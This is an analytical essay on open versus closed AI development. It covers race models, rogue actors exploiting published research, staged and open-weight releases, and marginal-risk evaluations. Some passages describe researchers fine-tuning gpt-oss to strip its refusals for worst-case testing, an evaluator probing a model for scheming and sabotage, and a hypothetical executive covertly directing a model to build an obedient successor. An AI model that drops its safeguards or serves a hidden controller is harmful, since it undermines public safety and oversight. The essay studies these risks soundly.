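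A bigger lead isn't always safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Emery-Xu and colleagues model states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. In their model, a larger lead lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A bitter rival that has fallen far behind may decide that an untested system is its only hope. If a closed American developer built a long lead and China considered this intolerable, China might rush out an untested system, even though the lead was supposed to make rushing unnecessary.

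Openness could help here by making rivals less hostile. Bostrom himself suggested that developers who expect to share in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. A habit of openness might persuade them that the winner will share. But he also noted that a developer can't convincingly promise to share while keeping the option of closing up when the critical time comes.

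In the 2013 model, when everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk depends only on the number of teams and on the spread of capabilities (μ) divided by the enmity. So if openness halved both the spread and the enmity, the risk would stay the same. Five teams with a μ of 4 and an enmity of 1 face a 45% risk of disaster, and so do five teams with a μ of 2 and an enmity of 0.5. But openness also lets more teams into the race. To make the race safer overall, it would have to reduce enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the spread of capabilities, and nobody has measured either effect.

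The leader in a race may be able to reduce hostility without giving up its lead. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. Sharing knowledge makes such a race safer only because the leader can withhold it from a state that refuses the deal, so a leader that has already published everything has nothing to offer.

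In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) has since proposed sharing profits and shareholder votes instead of algorithms. Companies building AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) should let people and governments all over the world buy their shares. A Chinese fund that owned part of an American company would profit from its success, which might make China a little less desperate to beat that company. Bostrom presented the idea as an option worth comparing with others, and said he didn't have a very high level of conviction in it.

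In the same paper, he repeats his older worry that a front-runner may need to slow down while its safety team catches up, and that close rivals make this harder. But he now takes no side on whether the world should have one AGI company or several. He writes that competition is good if AGI is basically another useful technology, but that governments might have reason to license a single company or force rivals to merge if it carries extraordinary risks.

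### If attack is cheaper than defence

Bostrom also thought that openness makes a singleton less likely, and that this might be catastrophic because, at some level of technology, attack may be far easier than defence. His engineered microorganism was one example, but the same could happen with cyberweapons, drones, molecular nanotechnology or some weapon that only a superintelligence would invent. A world that can't coordinate would have to rely on luck to avoid disaster from each of them.

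The arithmetic resembles that of the careless developer, except that the risk recurs every year. Suppose a hundred independent groups could each destroy a large part of the natural world, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that at least one does is about 10% in the first year and 63% over ten years. Even if ninety-nine of the groups behave well, they don't reduce the risk from the hundredth unless they can stop it.

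A singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, could solve global coordination problems. Bostrom thought one might be easier to establish if only a few actors had advanced AI at first. A singleton needn't be a dictatorship, so someone can consistently want one and still fear that a small group will capture the future. Openness makes both a singleton and capture by a small group less likely. Bostrom judged that, on balance, the political effects of openness increase existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential.

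That judgement is less secure than his point about pausing. It depends on how likely a singleton would be to become a tyranny, which he didn't estimate, and a tyranny with no outside rivals could last a very long time. It also depends on attackers keeping their advantage. If defenders with advanced AI can usually keep up, a world of many powers may be dangerous but survivable. In his 2025 paper he gives more attention to the opposite danger, and he prefers widely owned companies to a secret government project partly because they may make extreme concentrations of power less likely.

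### Present people and future people

Bostrom's verdict also depends on whose interests count. If future generations matter as much as people alive today, human extinction is a far greater loss than a delay. Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would then justify slower progress or less equal access to AI.

If people alive today count for much more, the date when a superintelligence could cure their diseases becomes very important, because almost 1% of them die each year. A close race also looks better because it makes the benefits more likely to be widely shared. In another endnote, Bostrom reasoned that a person gains far more by getting *some* share of an enormous fortune than by getting a large share instead of a small one. Someone who thinks this way will care most about not being shut out and will find a monopoly more frightening. Bostrom has since raised the possibility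 that, if the fortune were large enough, one slightly generous owner could give everybody more than they could use, which would make a monopoly less frightening. He added that the assumptions behind this might not hold.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what would be best for people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by ending ageing. Launching one immediately gives them a longer life expectancy than never launching one if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below about 97%.

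Developers can also delay a launch, which is useful if safety research is making progress, but people die in the meantime. By Bostrom's basic formula, if a launch today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone and the risk halves each year, the best delay is about two and a half years, by which time the risk has fallen to a little over 3%. His more elaborate models lead to similar advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He means that developers should move quickly to AGI and then, in many cases, pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

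The mathematician Olle Häggström read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances. His reading fits the first half of the paper's advice, because in many of Bostrom's scenarios it is best to reach AGI sooner than would happen by default. But the paper doesn't replace the older argument about existential risk. Bostrom says in a preface that he had planned to analyse the timing from that point of view as well, but set this aside for future work "which might never get done".

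Because of the second half of the advice, how long the leader can afford to wait matters even to people who want AGI soon. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after an AGI-ready system exists, when researchers can study the system and use it to help them. He considers a voluntary pause by the front-runner relatively attractive because it requires no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that any current lead is only a few months. In the example with a 20% risk that halves each year, a developer three months ahead could wait three months and launch at a risk of about 17%, but the best policy for people alive today would be to wait until the risk was close to 3%.

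## The rogue actor who finishes first using everyone else's work

Bostrom worried that a careful leader couldn't pause without being overtaken by close rivals. A related worry is that one of those rivals might be a group that could never have built advanced AI alone. It might take what careful researchers publish, add the little that is missing, and launch the result before anyone has made it safe.

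### Alexander's careful and careless researchers

Scott Alexander's December 2015 essay on Slate Star Codex opens with an invented history of the atomic bomb. In 1920, some elites fear that one nation will monopolise the bomb, because the world has few sources of uranium. They design a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from Model T engine parts, but a badly built one destroys a whole hemisphere. They send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

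In the story, one clumsy builder is enough to cause a disaster, even if nobody wants one. But Alexander assumes that the bomb is cheap to build once people know the principles, and much of the disagreement is about whether the same is true of AI.

Alexander then turned to AI. Altman and Levy had discussed what "Dr. Evil" might do with OpenAI's work, but Alexander thought this was the wrong villain to worry about. If anybody at all could control the first superintelligence, he wrote, that would already be better than we have any right to expect. He instead imagined a race between "Dr. Good", who tests an AI for as long as it takes to be confident in it, and "Dr. Amoral", who just wants to finish first.

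Dr. Amoral skips years of testing, so he wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would understand the danger and all join Dr. Good, which would make the race unfair and give the team a big enough lead to have time to test. But if Dr. Good publishes the principles of AI while still testing, Dr. Amoral only has to download the better team's work and run it on his supercomputer.

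Dr. Good might still have time to react if AI improved slowly, but Alexander gave reasons to expect a fast takeoff. Evolution took twenty million years to go from cows to hominids with spears, but only a few tens of thousands more to reach people with nuclear weapons. He guessed that once researchers have a few basic principles, they might reach human intelligence and then superintelligence mostly by simulating more neurons. A design that behaved well when it was as smart as a cow could then become superhuman before anyone tested it at the levels in between.

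The comparison with evolution is at least as good an argument for the power of shared learning as for sudden jumps in intelligence. People in 1945 didn't have much better brains than people tens of thousands of years earlier, but they had far more accumulated knowledge.

Alexander nevertheless expected a fast takeoff. In an earlier wording of the Slate Star Codex essay, he wrote that he thought AI becomes superhuman very quickly and is very hard to control without preparation.

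### Sutskever's email

OpenAI's founders discussed the essay privately within weeks. On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to it and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. The emails later became evidence in a lawsuit between Musk and Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces them.

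Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, replied the same day. He summarised the danger by saying that if a hard takeoff (another name for a fast one) occurs, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, open-sourcing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" build the unsafe one. He didn't dispute this reasoning, and wrote that OpenAI should start being less open as it got closer to building AI. Until then, he wrote, sharing everything was right for recruiting staff, and Musk answered "Yup" to the email.

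OpenAI (2024) published the exchange that March to defend itself against Musk, who was suing it. The main text of its post quoted Sutskever's advice to become less open but left out his reason for it. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* drew attention to the sentence about a hard takeoff.

The email shows that people who had just promised to share everything took the objection seriously in private. It isn't evidence that a hard takeoff will happen, because Sutskever only considered what would follow if one did. He also emphasized hardware more than Alexander had, and someone with an "overwhelming" amount of it is more likely to run a government or a large company than to work in a garage.

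### The argument in five premises

The full argument that openness could let a rogue actor win is as follows:

1. Most of what someone needs to build self-improving AI is public.
2. Safety work costs time, and a rogue actor skips it.
3. The rogue actor takes from the public pool and keeps its own results secret.
4. It has enough computing power to use what it takes.
5. Takeoff is fast enough to turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage.

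If each premise had a 70% chance of being true, and they were independent, there would be a 17% chance that all five were true, which is frighteningly high for something that might end in human extinction. But the premises aren't independent. For example, a discovery that made AI a thousand times cheaper to train would give many more people enough computing power and would probably also make takeoff faster.

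If the important knowledge is secret, the rogue actor has to rediscover it or steal it. But many methods for automating AI research are public. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes published systems that write training code, search for better algorithms, or carry out whole research projects from idea to finished paper. According to the paper, though, it is unclear how well current self-improvement loops work for frontier AI research.

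The term "self-improvement" also covers much weaker processes than the one Alexander feared. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers apply it to models that revise their own answers, models that train on data they generated, and agents that rewrite their own code. A rogue actor would need something closer to what the survey calls "closing the loop", where AI agents design and train their successors. A public method for getting a chatbot to correct its own essays does little to help anyone achieve that.

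The leading laboratories also publish less than they did in 2015. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don't Include Open Source AI* quotes a forecast that open models would fall far behind because these laboratories had stopped publishing their advances. It replies that the gap was only about a year and seemed to be closing. This suggests that secrecy has slowed other developers less than the forecast expected. It doesn't show that the recipe for the next model is public, because developers can also catch up by rediscovering a method or imitating a finished model.

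A rogue actor could also use an open model as a research assistant. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how much they could speed up AI research. To reach OpenAI's "High" level, the models had to help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that they clearly fell short. Open models have improved a great deal since then, so that result is weak evidence that current ones would also fall short.

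If safety work takes no extra time, Dr. Amoral gains nothing by skipping it, and Dr. Good's larger team will probably finish first. Someone who wants to rule the world could still win, but would have no head start. However, safety work may start to take more time just when AI begins to do the research. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that if AI made development thirty times faster, people might need to review for thirty times as many hours to keep pace. A careful developer would have to find those hours or slow down, while a careless one would skip the review.

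**Nobody could make the rogue actor share its results** so that everyone else could catch up. Altman told Levy that people who repurposed OpenAI's work wouldn't have to share what they made. Some open-source licences require people who distribute an altered program to publish their changes, but generally not people who run it only for themselves. A hostile government could also ignore these licences.

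Even ordinary companies may use others' work without sharing their own once they are ahead. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) doubts that a Chinese laboratory whose models beat Claude or GPT would release their weights. The essay attributes today's open releases to temporary conditions, including heavy investment in AI and the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that is open while behind may therefore become secretive once it leads, without having planned to deceive anyone.

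Secrecy matters more for Dr. Evil than for Dr. Amoral. Someone who wants to dominate others needs to stop them from copying the winning system. But if Dr. Amoral launches an AI that escapes everyone's control, having published the design won't help much.

**A rogue actor that lacks computing power** can't train or run the system it knows how to build. This is the main reason Alexander has changed his mind. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he recalled that he and others had objected to OpenAI's plan before they knew about computing power, training and scaling. They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with an open model "could be their own frontier lab". He wrote that people can now use an open model but not improve it. He describes himself as neutral about open-weight AI.

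This claim is a little too strong, because developers do improve open models by fine-tuning them. His point holds if he means that downloading a model doesn't enable an ordinary person to build one better than the best at OpenAI or Anthropic. It is much less reassuring about a rogue government with large data centres, or about a future discovery that makes training cheap.

If takeoff is slow, a rogue actor that gets a few months ahead has no time to win before others respond. Large companies and governments can use the same public research on more computers. Alexander thinks closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, and that if the closed ones are safe, they can use those months to warn people and prepare for the danger. In a fast takeoff, a six-month lead could be too long for anyone to overcome. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* quotes Dario Amodei's view that,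 since AI can eventually help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counters that making better chips takes physical work, which would slow this process.

If takeoff were slow or hardware were scarce, criminals could still misuse open models, but they couldn't leap from a modest start to power over everyone else. The possibility of that leap distinguishes this argument from ordinary worries about misuse.

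### Why openness can favour a small group

Bostrom explained how sharing ideas could help a small group win. If all development is closed, each group has to make every discovery itself, which gives large groups an enormous advantage unless the design turns out to be extremely simple. If development is open, the winner may only have to add one final insight to what everyone already knows, so a group's chance of winning is roughly proportional to its size.

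He illustrated this in an endnote with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Suppose that building an AI takes *k* missing ideas, and that each researcher comes up with any particular idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, the chance that a lone researcher has found a given idea is

*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*).

A group of *n* researchers who share everything with each other has a chance of

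*q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*).

Both need all *k* ideas, so the lone researcher succeeds with probability *p*ᵏ and the group with *q*ᵏ. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)ᵏ times as likely to succeed.

Bostrom gave no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose *r* is 0.001, so that one researcher would take a thousand years on average to find a particular idea, and that a lone researcher and a group of 100 each have five years. If one idea is missing, the lone researcher has a 0.5% chance of finding it and the group has a 39% chance, so the group's advantage is a factor of about 79. The factor is less than 100 because the group gains nothing when a second member finds the same idea.

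If five ideas are missing, the group's chance of finding them all falls to just under 1%, and the lone researcher's to about three in a trillion. The group is then about 3 billion times as likely to succeed.

Suppose that other people find and publish four of the five ideas. The group and the lone researcher now each need only one more, so the group's advantage drops from 3 billion to 79. Publication also helps the group, raising its chance from about 1% to 39%. But the lone researcher, whom the group could previously ignore, now has a small but real chance.

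There may also be many lone researchers. Suppose 50 outsiders are working separately on the last idea, competing with a laboratory of 100 people, and all 150 are equally likely to find it first. The chance that some outsider beats the laboratory is then one in three, and any single outsider's chance is 1 in 150. If five of the outsiders are rogue actors, the chance that one of them finds it first is 1 in 30. If all five ideas were missing and nobody shared anything, the chance that any of the 50 outsiders would find them all within five years would be less than one in six billion.

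In reality, some researchers are much better than others, and one discovery often makes the next one easier. A paper may leave out practical details that only the laboratory's staff know. Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, and people could believe for decades that only one was left. These complications change the numbers a great deal, but publishing most of the ideas still reduces the advantage of being able to find many of them.

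### Taking without giving back

The same model can show how much a rogue team gains by keeping its own discoveries secret. Suppose a rogue team of ten competes with a laboratory of 100, and each researcher again finds any given idea at the same rate. The table gives the chance that the rogue team is first to have every missing idea.

| Missing ideas | Both keep everything secret | Both publish everything except the final idea | The laboratory publishes and the rogue team doesn't |
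|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 9% | 20% |

If one idea is missing, the rogue team has ten of the 110 researchers and wins about one race in eleven, whatever anyone publishes. If five are missing, it has almost no chance in a closed race, because it has to find all five itself. If both sides share, its chance is again about one in eleven. If it reads the laboratory's papers and publishes nothing, its chance rises to one in five.

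This happens because the rogue team only has to find the idea that the laboratory finds last, and it can do this at any point in the race. It doesn't have to be better than the laboratory at finding ideas in general. It might find that idea early, keep quiet, and wait for the laboratory to publish the other four, and the laboratory wouldn't know that its fourth paper had given the rogue team the last idea it needed.

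Defenders of openness can reply that sharing would also make the careful side stronger. Open research might attract far more people than a single closed laboratory could hire, and a team that never shared might struggle to get help. If 1,000 researchers publish their work instead of 100, the secretive team's chance of finishing first when five ideas are missing falls from 20% to about 2%. But this is still about fifteen times its chance in a closed race against a laboratory of 100, so the open side needs to be far larger to make up for what it gives away.

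The final idea is the most dangerous one to publish. Suppose the laboratory finds it and then needs six months for safety work. If the laboratory keeps the idea private, the rogue team has to find it independently in that time, and its chance of doing so, at the same rate as before, is 0.5%. If the laboratory publishes the idea, the rogue team can start building immediately, and the laboratory will finish its safety work first only if the rogue team lacks the computers or takes more than six months to build.

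People may not know which idea is the last one needed until they try it. A researcher could publish what looks like a modest improvement in training, and someone else could discover that it was enough to make an AI that improves itself.

### Openness can prevent a monopoly or help create one

Bostrom claimed that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise AI, but that it can make it more likely that a small group will capture the future. These claims are compatible because they are about different bottlenecks.

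Suppose that advanced AI needs an enormous data centre and that five companies each have one. If the companies work in secret, one may find a much better algorithm and pull far ahead of the other four. If they all publish their algorithms, all five can build the new system. A small group without a data centre still can't build it, even with the published algorithms. Openness lowers the chance of a monopoly here because hardware is the constraint, and several companies have the hardware.

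Suppose there is a hardware overhang, so that thousands of groups already have enough computing power, and past openness has given them all but one idea of the design. Whoever finds that idea can start immediately, and if takeoff is fast and the finder keeps quiet, nobody else will have time to copy it. Openness raises the chance of a monopoly here because it has put so many groups one idea away from a winning system, including small groups that would have had no hope in a closed race.

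A large laboratory might have found the missing ideas eventually and gained a monopoly itself. Openness can therefore affect how likely a monopoly is, when it arrives and who has it. In the example with five missing ideas, a closed laboratory of 100 has just under a 1% chance of finding them all within five years. If that laboratory and the 50 outsiders share everything except the final idea, the chance that one of them completes the set in that time is about 4%. If someone does complete it, there is a one-in-three chance that it is an outsider.

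Bostrom's point that openness favours existing governments and elites also holds only if hardware is the bottleneck. If software is the bottleneck, openness may reduce their influence, because it helps what he called a "guy in a garage". He didn't know which would be the bottleneck, so he considered the overall effect ambiguous. Alexander's reversal depends on hardware being the bottleneck. He could be wrong even if hardware is scarce now, because researchers may later find a way to train much stronger models with what many groups already own.

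### Secrecy can also produce a lone winner

In the closed version of Bostrom's model, a large laboratory is billions of times as likely to succeed as a person working alone. This is reassuring only if the laboratory is careful and well meaning. The rogue actor could be a government that runs the largest project in the world and intends to dominate its neighbours, and secrecy would then protect its lead.

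An insider could also take over a laboratory that started with good intentions. OpenAI's founders worried about this among themselves. According to OpenAI, when they discussed creating a for-profit company in late 2017, Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. OpenAI wrote this account while Musk was suing it, but emails from the time show that the founders had this fear. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Greg Brockman and Sutskever told Musk it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he "could become a dictator" if he chose to. They also reminded him that he feared Hassabis might use AI to create a dictatorship.

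The open letter that Nvidia's chief executive promoted in July 2026 warned that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). An executive at a closed laboratory might have its strongest model work on a successor that obeys only him, without the public or most of the staff knowing.

Secrecy also fails if someone steals the model's weights. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that nobody can "unrelease" them afterwards. A theft could be worse than an open release in one respect, because the thief would have the model while most potential defenders would not. But an open release makes the model available to every rogue actor at once, without any of them having to get past the laboratory's security.

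Whether openness makes a rogue winner more likely therefore depends partly on whether outsiders are more dangerous than the laboratory. Suppose a closed laboratory is certain to win and has a 10% chance of being, or becoming, a rogue actor. With openness, it has a two-in-three chance of finding the final idea before the 50 outsiders do. Openness then raises the chance of a rogue winner from 10% to 15% if a quarter of the outsiders are rogue actors, but lowers it to 8% if only 4% of them are. Someone who distrusts the leading companies more than the people who might overtake them can therefore accept all five premises and still consistently prefer openness.

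But this calculation assumes that whoever finds the final idea keeps it private, so only one group can use it. If a well-meaning finder publishes it, every outsider with enough computers can launch the system, and the careful ones can't stop the others. If there are 50 such outsiders, each with an independent 4% chance of being a rogue actor, there is an 87% chance that at least one is.

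## Partial openness: open early, closed later, or released in stages

Most people in this dispute want developers to publish some things and keep others private. They disagree about which things and when, and every compromise loses some of the benefits of openness.

### What Bostrom would open

Bostrom judged each kind of openness separately.

| What a developer publishes | Bostrom's verdict | Main reason |
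|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good | Other developers can use them, and outsiders can improve them |
| Goals, values and governance | Good | Projects with widely attractive goals gain support, and rivals have more reason to trust each other |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but the race may become more intense |
| Science and source code | Depends on timing | They are useful now, but they bring rivals closer together near the end |

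He thought data sets were much like science and code, except that developers also have to protect people's privacy.

The first verdict holds only if openness about safety doesn't reveal too much else. This condition is hard to meet when the same technique makes a model both safer and more useful. Bengio and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, among the technical safeguards. But this training also makes a model more helpful, so a developer that publishes a better version of the technique also helps its rivals build a better product.

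Bostrom expected openness about capabilities to make nationalisation more likely, since a government that can see what each laboratory's AI can do knows when and where to step in. Publishing science and code may have the opposite effect, because it leaves less for a government to take over. He also expected people to disagree about who should be informed. Some would rather inform a few experts, and point to the European debates over genetically modified crops as a warning about involving the public. Others think the matter is too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials.

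### Open early, closed later

The effect of sharing science and code openly depends on how far away advanced AI is. Suppose competitors learn of any new idea within two years, whether or not its discoverer publishes it. If the first superintelligence is ten years away, publishing the idea today doesn't reduce anyone's lead in the final stage, because everybody would have it by then anyway. If it is one year away, publishing gives the idea to rivals who would otherwise not have learned of it in time.

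A developer could therefore publish freely for years, gain the benefits, and stop as the critical time approaches. Bostrom thought this might work, and that even people who oppose openness later could favour it early on.

A developer that starts open but can close whenever it likes can't convincingly promise to keep sharing. Its early openness therefore gives rivals little reason to stop rushing and can't prevent a monopoly over advanced AI, which many supporters want openness to do, because preventing one requires openness in the final stages of development. If the developer bound itself to publish everything, perhaps by contract, rivals might believe it, but it would give up the lead it needs to pause for safety.

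Bostrom suggested other ways for rivals to gain from each other's success, such as holding each other's stock or running joint research ventures. These share the profits of AI without necessarily sharing the algorithms. He also thought early openness might become a habit that is hard to break, and so work as a commitment after all. But such a habit would also prevent a developer from closing in time.

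In an endnote, he added that starting open might be a mistake if it is easier to go from closed to open than from open to closed. That is certainly the case for a single model, because nobody can undo its release. A company can reverse its general policy much more easily, by keeping its next model private. The public may then have permanent copies of the old models but only a promise about the new ones, which the company can drop at any time.

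### OpenAI as a test case

OpenAI has tried several of these policies. When it began in 2015, it promised to share its work broadly. Within a month, its research chief privately told the other founders that it should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Outsiders who relied on the promise didn't know about this plan.

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive text. It published a small version in February and larger ones over the following months, ending in November with the full model of 1.5 billion parameters. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI wrote that its findings during the staged release, including those from work with outside partners, had made it confident enough to release the full model. It had seen many good uses, but expected that misusing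 language models would take less skill and money over time.

GPT-2 was a weak model by later standards. The lack of a disaster may show that releasing it gradually was wise, or only that the model posed little danger.

By 2023 OpenAI had become much more secretive. It left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted, because a company could withhold the same details for either one. GPT-4 was far from superintelligent, so Bostrom's argument about the final stage supports this secrecy only if OpenAI thought that stage was near enough for GPT-4's methods to give rivals an advantage in it.

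In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, while keeping stronger models closed. Under this fourth policy, a company opens models that are no longer its best. Hospitals and researchers get something useful, and the company keeps its lead. But the policy falls far short of Altman's 2015 statement that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone.

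### What would this release add?

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on an estimate of the model's marginal risk, the risk it would add beyond that of existing models and tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions: whether attackers could retrain the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that the model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The first question is about the model's absolute danger, and only the second is about marginal risk.

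To answer them, OpenAI attacked its own model, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes a hypothetical attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who can't train such a model from scratch but can retrain an existing one. The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its other abilities.

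They then trained it to search the web and to answer biology questions, including questions about laboratory instructions in which another model had planted errors. The retrained model generally did better in biology than the other open models they compared, but by small margins on most tests. It scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and it was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions.

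The hacking results were weaker. Training the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions hardly improved its scores on harder ones. In simulated computer networks, where it had to chain many steps together, it never succeeded without hints. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching a copy of some software for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live system would probably attract attention first.

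OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models and that its marginal risk was small. The comparison was in one way unfavourable to gpt-oss, because the researchers gave this harmful training only to their own model. But real attackers might do better than OpenAI did, because the researchers had relatively little training data, used simple tools, and had no examples of previously unknown software flaws to train on.

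The risk added by releasing a model also depends on the attacker. A model that adds almost nothing to what a government can do might help an amateur a great deal. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should specify an attacker's skills, money, organisation and available time before testing. Zhang also notes that estimates of marginal risk are hard to compare unless they use the same baseline.

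In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab thought it was important, but not enough, to show that its open-weight model Inkling didn't extend the most dangerous capabilities of open models. It also considered whether Inkling might make existing capabilities easier to use, because the model handles images and sound and is easy to customise. Instructions that beginners can follow may be more dangerous than better ones that only experts understand.

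The company ran its own tests on Inkling, retrained it to look for the worst capabilities it could be given, and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, Apollo Research, looked for scheming and sabotage. In the company's own tests, Inkling performed similarly to other open-weight models, and the company concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add material risk.

That is reassuring if the other open models are safe enough. By July 2026, those models were much stronger than the ones OpenAI had used for comparison a year earlier, so Inkling could have been considerably more dangerous than gpt-oss and still have added almost nothing to the risk they already posed.

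### Small increases add up

The small increases in risk that worry Bengio and colleagues can add up quickly. If ten releases each raise the existing risk by 5%, the total increase is about 63%, because 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63. After twenty releases, the risk is more than two and a half times what it was at the start, even though no developer raised the existing risk by more than 5%.

How bad this is depends on the initial risk. A 63% increase raises a yearly risk of one in a million to 1.63 in a million, which few people would notice, but it raises a yearly risk of 1% to 1.63%. The increases add up only if each model gives attackers something new. Ten equally capable models from ten companies may be little more dangerous than one, since an attacker needs only one.

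Measuring risk from a fixed starting point would prevent developers from ignoring the total increase. If they agreed never to let open models raise the risk more than 25% above its level in a particular year, the fifth release in this example would break the limit. They could also refuse to release any model above a set level of capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes this approach, calling it irresponsible to release the weights of any model that can create weapons of mass destruction. Below that level, it recommends weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each release instead of promising in advance to publish weights.

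OpenAI's researchers also recommended considering absolute as well as marginal risk. They warned that a series of releases could otherwise make open models dangerous without any single release being a clear step up from the last. But under a fixed risk limit, once somebody has released a model above it, a careful developer that withholds a similar model gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm.

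### Releasing in stages

Staged release lets a developer gather evidence before it takes an irreversible step. The stages can differ in what the developer releases or in who receives it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in progressively larger versions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) uses the term in this sense, where the developer releases each larger model only if nobody has seen meaningful misuse of the smaller one. Bengio and colleagues use it for giving the same model to progressively larger groups, perhaps after evaluators have had private access. Developers of open models may also choose to delay a release, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

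Thinking Machines Lab would choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. A developer might first let people use the model through a monitored service, then let them fine-tune it on the developer's computers, and publish the weights last. Security teams could repair their systems in the meantime, so a model too dangerous to publish today might become acceptable later.

The company admits that although defenders learn by working with capable models, every expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. The stages also have to be short, because AI improves so quickly that lessons from an old model may soon be out of date. But someone building a biological weapon may need longer than a stage lasts, and would leave no sign of misuse for the developer to find. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the European think tank CFG, cautions against treating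 the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety.

Open weights pose a specific problem for staged release because the last step, publishing the weights, differs in kind from the earlier ones. While the developer runs the model, it can monitor users, block them and fix faults, but it learns little about what people would do with a copy they could change in secret. Letting users fine-tune the model on the developer's computers helps somewhat, but criminals are unlikely to try their worst ideas where the developer can see them.

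Developers can fill some of the gap by attacking their own models, as OpenAI did, though if their attack fails, someone else may still find a better one. The machine-learning professor David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but can't show it is safe. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend stricter limits before an open release than before a closed one, since the developer of a closed model can correct some mistakes after release.

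Staging also lets the developer decide who can use a model before its full release. A well-known security company will probably get access before a small hospital in a poor country, although the hospital may have more trouble defending itself. Open weights were meant to end the dependence on a few companies, and staging brings it back, at least for a while.

Finally, a staged release achieves little if another developer immediately publishes an equally capable model. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it knew that others were trying to reproduce the model but mostly couldn't find out how far they had got. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* recommended better communication between laboratories, since the effect of publishing often depends on what others publish.

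### The most optimistic developer decides for everyone

Suppose several developers each have a similar model and want only what is best for the world. Most think releasing it would be harmful, but one disagrees and publishes the weights. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When any member of a group can act alone, the group acts too often, because the member who most overestimates the value of acting decides for everyone.

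One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them before 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two and reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. A more debatable example is the *Progressive*, a magazine whose staff worked out how the hydrogen bomb works and published their findings in the late 1970s. At least four governments are thought to have known how it works and kept it secret. The staff believed that secrecy let a small security elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and the three philosophers thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

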